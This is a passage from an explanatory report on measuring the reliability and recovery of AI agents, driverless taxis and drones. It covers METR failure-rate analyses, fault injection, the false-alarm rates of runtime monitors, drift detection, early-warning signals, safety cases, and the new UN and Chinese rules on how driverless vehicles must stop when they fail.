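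Zhao's main analyses of METR's records did not point clearly to a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, runs launched at separate times all pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, the same was true of three of the five models that could be checked. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, the result disappeared for all ten leading models. Zhao also cites an analysis of runs in groups of four. If the failure rate were constant, the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time would be shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of 4, but the observed factor was only about 2.3 to 2.4.

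A rising rate could mean that early mistakes make later ones more likely. It could also mean that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour one, regardless of what happens during the task. The result describes what happens during a task only if a short task resembles the beginning of a long one, which METR's data can't confirm.

The choice of statistical model matters most to people who need very high reliability. If the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview is taken to be exactly 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The type of curve METR uses, fitted to the same 16 hours and the measured 80% horizon, gives about 4 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

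None of these horizons measures resilience to changed surroundings. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary, Naam argues that agents' progress on real work is now diverging from the benchmark. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's internal tasks differ from METR's and were done under different conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from disturbances.

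### Measuring recovery

None of the twelve Princeton metrics measures recovery time. Rabanser and colleagues exclude time to repair because they regard it as a property of the infrastructure that runs the agent. That is reasonable for a crashed server, but the extra work an agent does to recover from an error is part of its behaviour. The study of simulated household robots measured this extra work, and the same approach suits software agents.

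An engineer could inject one fault at a chosen step of a long task, such as a timeout on the tenth of forty bookings, and compare the run with an undisturbed one. The agent has recovered when it is making correct bookings again and has undone any harm, such as a double charge. The engineer can then measure how much extra time or how many extra steps the agent needed to recover.

Average recovery time is misleading if it leaves out the runs that never recover. In an invented example, agent A recovers in 18 of 20 runs, taking 6 minutes on average, and agent B recovers in 8 of 20, taking 2 minutes on average. B's average is a third of A's, but it leaves out B's 12 failed runs. If every recovery took 10 minutes or less, the share of runs that recovered within 10 minutes is 90% for A and 40% for B.

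When several agents work together, recovery time should be measured until the last effect of the fault is gone. Suppose one agent looks up flights, a second books them and a third writes to the travellers. The first reads an old timetable and corrects itself after two minutes. By then the second has made six wrong bookings, which take 15 minutes to cancel, and the last traveller gets a corrected message 40 minutes after the original error. The system's recovery time is 40 minutes, but someone who checked only the first agent's log would record it as two minutes.

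Adding agents that check one another may help less than expected. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents often share training data and fail in similar ways, so we can't assume their errors are independent when they take a majority vote, a problem also found in N-version programming forty years earlier. Their topics for further research include how errors spread between agents and how an agent should return to an earlier saved state.

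### Whether more capable models recover better

More capable models complete more tasks when tools fail, but they also complete more when nothing fails. On the Princeton tracker, the four most accurate agents have fault scores between 0.95 and 1.00, and the three least accurate all have 1.00. Three agents in the middle, with accuracies between 44% and 53%, have the lowest scores, from 0.81 to 0.92. So few faults reach the agents that these scores can't show whether capability improves recovery. A weak agent may score well because the tasks it can solve are short and involve few calls.

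METR's data don't settle the question either. Ord took a constant failure rate as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He noticed that people's success declined more slowly with task length. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant rate would give about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at catching their own errors, or the curve may only reflect a mixture of more and less skilled people, just as a mixture of tasks flattens an agent's curve. In Zhao's results, the signs of a rising failure rate are stronger in models with longer horizons, but Zhao declines to interpret this because it may depend on where the available tasks fall on each model's curve.

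Zhao recommends a more direct experiment that runs the same task at several lengths, repeats each version many times, and injects errors along the way. Engineers can put the same wrong booking into the work of a weaker and a stronger model, at a point both reach reliably, and count how often each model finds and corrects it.

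## Checking predictions in service and judging a claim of resilience

Testing lets a company predict, for example, that its taxis will complete 92% of trips in a new city, or that its booking agent will undo a double charge within ten minutes. Once the system is in service, the company can compare these predictions with what happens. It can also look for signs that the system will handle the next disturbance worse than the last one.

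### What to watch

Crashes and long outages are too rare to give early warning, so the company needs to track quantities that change sooner. One is spare capacity, which shrinks before the system saturates. Examples include the share of time that remote helpers are free and the battery charge left after a survey.

Operators can also measure how long the system takes to recover from small disturbances. In the invented fleet of 800 taxis and 70 helpers, a brief surge might leave 100 cars waiting for an answer. On a quiet day, when each car asks for help every 30 minutes, the helpers clear this backlog in under a minute. On a busy day, when each car asks every 6 minutes, they need about four minutes, although the usual wait for an answer is the same on both days.

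Near misses are far more common than crashes, so the company can detect a change sooner by tracking their rate. But it has to fix the definition of a near miss in advance and check that near misses still correlate with crashes. If a near miss means passing within a metre of another car, an update that makes the taxi brake harder could reduce near misses and cause more rear-end collisions.

A fall in requests for help could also mean either that the cars have become better at crossing junctions with dark signals or that they no longer request help when they should. To find out which, the company can show helpers a random sample of the cases in which a car didn't request help, and count how often they would have overruled it.

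Finally, the company should log every departure from the operational design domain, with the time the system took to notice it and to return. The system's own log will omit the departures it didn't recognise, so someone has to compare the trips with outside records, such as rainfall data.

### Runtime monitors and their false alarms

A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and warns or intervenes when the system violates a condition. The simplest kind checks a rule, such as the delivery drone's minimum distance of 1.5 metres from buildings. Others look for unfamiliar inputs, for example with the distance measure that RoboART applied to its edited photographs. These monitors can raise false alarms about harmless images and miss hazards that look familiar, such as floodwater that resembles wet asphalt.

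Dangerous moments are so rare that even an accurate monitor can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks a taxi once a second. It catches 95% of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. A million moments, or about 278 hours of driving, include 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor catches 95. They also include 999,900 safe ones, of which it flags 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

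95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Each car would produce about 36 false alarms an hour. If every alarm went to a remote helper, a fleet of 800 cars would send 480 requests a minute, more than three times as many as the 70 helpers can answer. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 safe moments.

The same monitor is much more useful in a storm. If one moment in 100 is dangerous, about half its alarms are right. The company can therefore let the monitor intervene more readily in bad weather and match the response to the strength of the evidence. Slowing down slightly after a false alarm does little harm, but braking hard on a motorway could cause a crash.

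If false alarms were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row would cut them to one in a million. They usually aren't independent, because a cause such as glare from a low sun can last for minutes. Waiting also delays the response by two seconds, in which a taxi at 40 mph travels 36 metres.

### Monitors for robot arms

Recent work on robots addresses how to set the alarm threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) tests a monitor on three vision-language-action policies, programs that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor gives each moment a failure score, and the researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction, which needs only examples of success. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) also addresses how to detect failures without examples of failure, in robots that learn by imitation.

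In a simple version, engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest failure score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. *FailureSpot* uses a threshold that changes during the run, because scores rise and fall as the robot works through a task.

This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any failures. It also holds only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones. *FailureSpot* takes its successful runs from tasks the monitor has already seen, so the false alarm rate could exceed 5% in a new kitchen. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered examples make a monitor more dependable when conditions shift.

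*FailureSpot* reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad moments that the monitor flags and the share of good moments that it leaves alone. The taxi monitor in the earlier example would score 97% on this measure, even though more than 99% of its alarms are false. Balanced accuracy is a fair way to compare monitors, but a buyer also needs to know how often failures occur in service.

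It also matters when a failure is detected. *FailureSpot* used a frame-by-frame review of the recordings to mark when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck. Detection at that point may be soon enough for an arm that has missed a cup, because it can try again, but it is too late for a taxi that has driven into a creek.

### Detecting drift

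Some changes are too slow to show in any single moment. Suppose a fleet normally makes 20 requests for help per 100 trips, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 3, and road works raise the average to 23. No single day looks alarming, but the excess adds up. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − 21.5)

Here xₙ is the day's figure, and 21.5 is halfway between the normal average and the average the engineers want to detect. On ordinary days the total tends to fall back to zero. After the road works start, it grows by about 1.5 a day. If the alarm sounds when the total passes 15, it will detect the change in about ten days on average, with a false alarm about once in two and a half years. A limit on each single day's figure, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about seven weeks to detect the change.

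The company has to keep the old average as its reference, because if it recalculates the average every week, a slow enough rise will never trigger an alarm. An alarm doesn't show whether performance has suffered or why, so engineers still have to check a sample of trips.

### Slower recovery as a sign of approaching collapse

A system that is losing stability may take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances before it fails altogether. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and have looked for it in the climate, ecosystems and diseases. In the simplest model, each deviation from normal is a fixed fraction, a, of the previous one, plus a small random push:

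xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ + noise

If a is 0.5, half of a push is left after one step. If a is 0.9, the push takes between six and seven steps to shrink by half. At a = 1, the system no longer returns to normal. In this model, a is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the next. The variance of the deviations is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), so it nearly quadruples as a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Engineers can therefore use a system's everyday jitter to estimate how quickly it recovers, without modeling the system or waiting for a serious disturbance.

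The best evidence for an engineered autonomous system comes from small four-propeller drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) trimmed the blades of one propeller in steps of 10% or 15%. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% during demanding manoeuvres. In 247 autonomous flights of about a minute each, the researchers calculated the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's corrections.

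The autocorrelation rose with damage. A reading from a drone with 15% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With 10% damage, it was higher only 59% of the time. A single reading would therefore be a poor alarm for moderate damage. The researchers also found it hard to distinguish moderate damage from the effects of wind. They included only flights that ended without a crash and calculated the readings afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how often an onboard monitor would have warned in time.

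In a follow-up, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they doubled the force tipping the pole over from its normal level, the average error in the pole's angle rose only from 2.4 to 2.8 thousandths of a radian. The error was larger than that at half the normal level, so it gave no clear warning. The autocorrelation, however, rose steadily, from 0.74 at the normal level to 0.79 at double and 0.83 at two and a half times. At three times the normal level, the pole fell in 98% of runs.

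They also tested whether gentle flying reveals a weakness that appears only in harder manoeuvres. In simulation, a drone that had lost 80% of one rotor's thrust could still hover, and its raised autocorrelation revealed the damage, but it lost control every time it tried to fly a figure of eight. In real flights with about 15% of one rotor's thrust gone, the hovering drone's readings looked the same as an undamaged drone's, and the difference appeared only in figures of eight. With 21.5% gone, hovering did reveal the problem, and all five attempts at a figure of eight ended in a crash or included uncontrolled climbs. A hover test before each mission would therefore have missed the milder damage.

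The theory applies when a system approaches collapse gradually or in small steps. A sudden fault gives no such warning. Engineers also need frequent measurements of a quantity that reflects the loss of stability, and a reference from when the system was healthy. If the system was already close to collapse when the reference was taken, it may fail before the readings change noticeably. Even a clear rise in the readings doesn't show how close the system is to collapse, so it can't replace a forecast of remaining life.

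Results from other fields are also a reason for caution. *Network resilience* (2020) describes 105 seizures in 28 people with epilepsy whose brain recordings showed no clear slowing beforehand. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that some systems collapse without slowing down, and that slowing down does not always lead to collapse.

Among autonomous systems, researchers have shown this slowing in small drones with damaged propellers, but many of the failures described earlier were sudden. Hakuto-R's filter worked until the lander passed over the first cliff, and a booking agent works until the airline reorders a list. Neither approaches failure gradually, so there is no slowing to detect.

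### Scoring earlier predictions

To score a prediction fairly, the company has to write it down beforehand, with the date, the software version, the conditions and what will count as success. It can grade predictions stated as probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect Brier score is usually 0, but the Princeton metrics subtract the score from 1, so a perfect result there is 1.

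Suppose a company predicted before each of ten storms that its fleet had a 90% chance of being back to normal within an hour, and the fleet did so after seven of them. The squared error is 0.01 for each success and 0.81 for each failure, which averages 0.25. Predicting 50% every time would have given the same average. But ten storms is a small sample. If the true chance were 90%, the fleet would still recover within an hour after seven or fewer of the ten storms about 7% of the time.

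If crashes are rare, anyone who predicts "no crash today" every day will score almost perfectly. The company should therefore compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as repeating last year's rate.

When a prediction turns out wrong, engineers need to know which part of it failed. They predicted that the taxi in the snowy city would complete 92.4% of its trips. Suppose it completes only 88%. In the records, 25% of trips were in snow instead of 20%, 55% were in dry weather instead of 60%, and the success rate in snow was 58% instead of 70%. Repeating the prediction with the actual weather gives 91%, so the weather accounts for about 1.5 points of the error, or a third of it. The other 3 points come from the taxi performing worse in snow than predicted.

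### Revising after an incident or an update

The more evidence a prediction rests on, the less a single incident should change it. Suppose a company predicted one flooding incident per million trips, and the first happens after 200,000 trips. If the prediction rested on one incident in a million earlier trips, the combined record is two in 1.2 million, or 1.7 per million. If it rested on ten incidents in ten million trips, the combined rate is 1.1 per million.

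This calculation works only if the earlier trips are still relevant. When Hakuto-R crossed the cliff, it disproved the assumption that a large jump in altitude means a broken sensor. Averaging that loss with earlier simulations over gentle ground would be a mistake, because every prediction that relied on the assumption must be discarded. After an incident, engineers should therefore identify the assumption behind it, then look for other predictions that depend on that assumption.

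After a software update, engineers should compare the old and new versions and keep separate scores for each. They may also have to reset the monitors. A monitor that uses a network's internal representation can lose its calibration when retraining changes that representation. A new controller may also have a different normal autocorrelation, so a reading that indicated danger before the update may now be harmless.

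### Judging a claim

Suppose a company claims that its taxis recover from 99.5% of disruptions within ten minutes, based on 2,000 disruptions. A regulator, buyer or journalist can examine the claim by asking six questions.

1. Which function does the claim cover? "Recover" might mean that the car moved again, that the passenger arrived, or that the car stopped blocking the road. A car can move again after an ambulance has already lost five minutes.
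2. In which conditions did the company collect the data? The answer should include the places, seasons, software versions and number of cars. A figure from a fleet of 200 may not hold for a fleet of 2,000 with the same number of helpers.
3. Which disturbances does the total include, and how severe were they? A success rate of 99.5% leaves ten failures. If 1,988 of the disruptions were double-parked vans and 12 were floods, all ten failures could have happened in floods, and the recovery rate in floods would be 17%.
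4. Whose data are they? It matters who decided what counted as a disruption, who timed the recoveries, and whether an outsider can check the raw logs. Independent data are best, but a company's own log is still useful if somebody else can recount it.
5. What did nobody test? The company should name the important gaps, such as losing the mobile network and the helpers at once, and explain how it expects the cars to behave.
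6. What result would refute the claim? If the company claims a 95% recovery rate in floods, three failures in the next ten floods would be strong evidence against it, because a fleet that good would fail that often only about 1% of the time. The company should commit to such a limit before the floods come.

If a company can't answer the last question, no one can test its claim. Missing answers to the other questions don't make the claim false, but they narrow what it covers. If the company has no data on floods, for example, the 99.5% figure covers double-parked vans but not floods.

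### How a safety case arranges the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses this approach, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as the main difference from traditional safety standards. The current edition is the third, from March 2023.

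A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as "a taxi that can't continue its trip will stop without endangering or obstructing anyone". That claim depends on others: the taxi recognises that it can't continue, it can reach a suitable place to stop, and it can do so when no remote helper is available. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as fault-injection tests, fleet simulations and service records. Setting out the claims this way makes gaps easier to find. If the only evidence for the third claim comes from days when helpers were available, a reviewer can see that this claim is unsupported.

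Doubt accumulates quickly when a claim depends on many others. Suppose the top claim needs ten supporting claims, and the company is 95% confident in each. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 60%. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 50%. A company can write a persuasive case by collecting only favourable evidence, so reviewers should look for a record of objections and of what the company did about them.

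UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), covers vehicles that drive with nobody supervising or ready to intervene. The argument for how a vehicle copes with a failure therefore can't rely on a driver taking over.

### What the rules require when a vehicle fails

The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules aren't yet binding everywhere. One of the two instruments, Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Canada has to write the framework into its own regulations before anyone can enforce it there (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous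 Vehicles*, 2026).

According to the same law firm, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their vehicles are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The vehicles can't rely on software that modifies itself by learning on the road. This helps evaluators because evidence about one version stays relevant until the next update. A Japanese official explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The quality of an assessment therefore depends heavily on how critically the assessors read the manufacturer's argument.

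The central idea for degraded operation is the minimal risk condition, a stable state the vehicle should reach when it can't safely continue. Draft text for the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, specifies when a vehicle must do this but not how. The vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, in a place such as its lane, the shoulder, somewhere off the highway or the nearest parking spot. A June proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, for example by using backups or withdrawing some driving functions.

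These stopping places differ greatly in risk. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such conditions, because a vehicle can lose different abilities. A taxi whose steering has failed may have to stop in its lane, but one that has lost a single camera can probably reach a car park. China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if the human driver fails to take over, the car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and should stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

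### Meeting a target without improving

A rule that counts failures to reach a minimal risk condition can miss the failures that matter most to other people. SAE's *ADS* (2026), the engineering society's April comment on the UN draft, noted that the draft did not require a report if a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place or if conflicts occurred on the way. For example, a taxi that stops in the only open lane of a snowy hill and blocks an ambulance could go unreported.

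Thresholds create a similar problem. If a company's helpers got every stuck car moving after 115 seconds, the company would have no stoppages under California's two-minute definition, but its cars could still block junctions for almost two minutes.

A company can also improve its success rate by refusing difficult work. If the taxi in the snowy city stopped running in snow, it would complete 98% of the trips it accepted, instead of 92.4%, but only 78% of all the trips people wanted. Suspending the service may well be the safest choice, and publishing both the 98% and the 78% shows the trade-off.

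Sometimes incident counts fall because the reporting rules change. In March 2026 NHTSA sought to extend its incident reporting for automated vehicles by three years, with lighter requirements that focus on safety-critical information. If reports drop after such a change, analysts can't treat the drop as evidence of safer vehicles until they recount the earlier incidents under the new rules.
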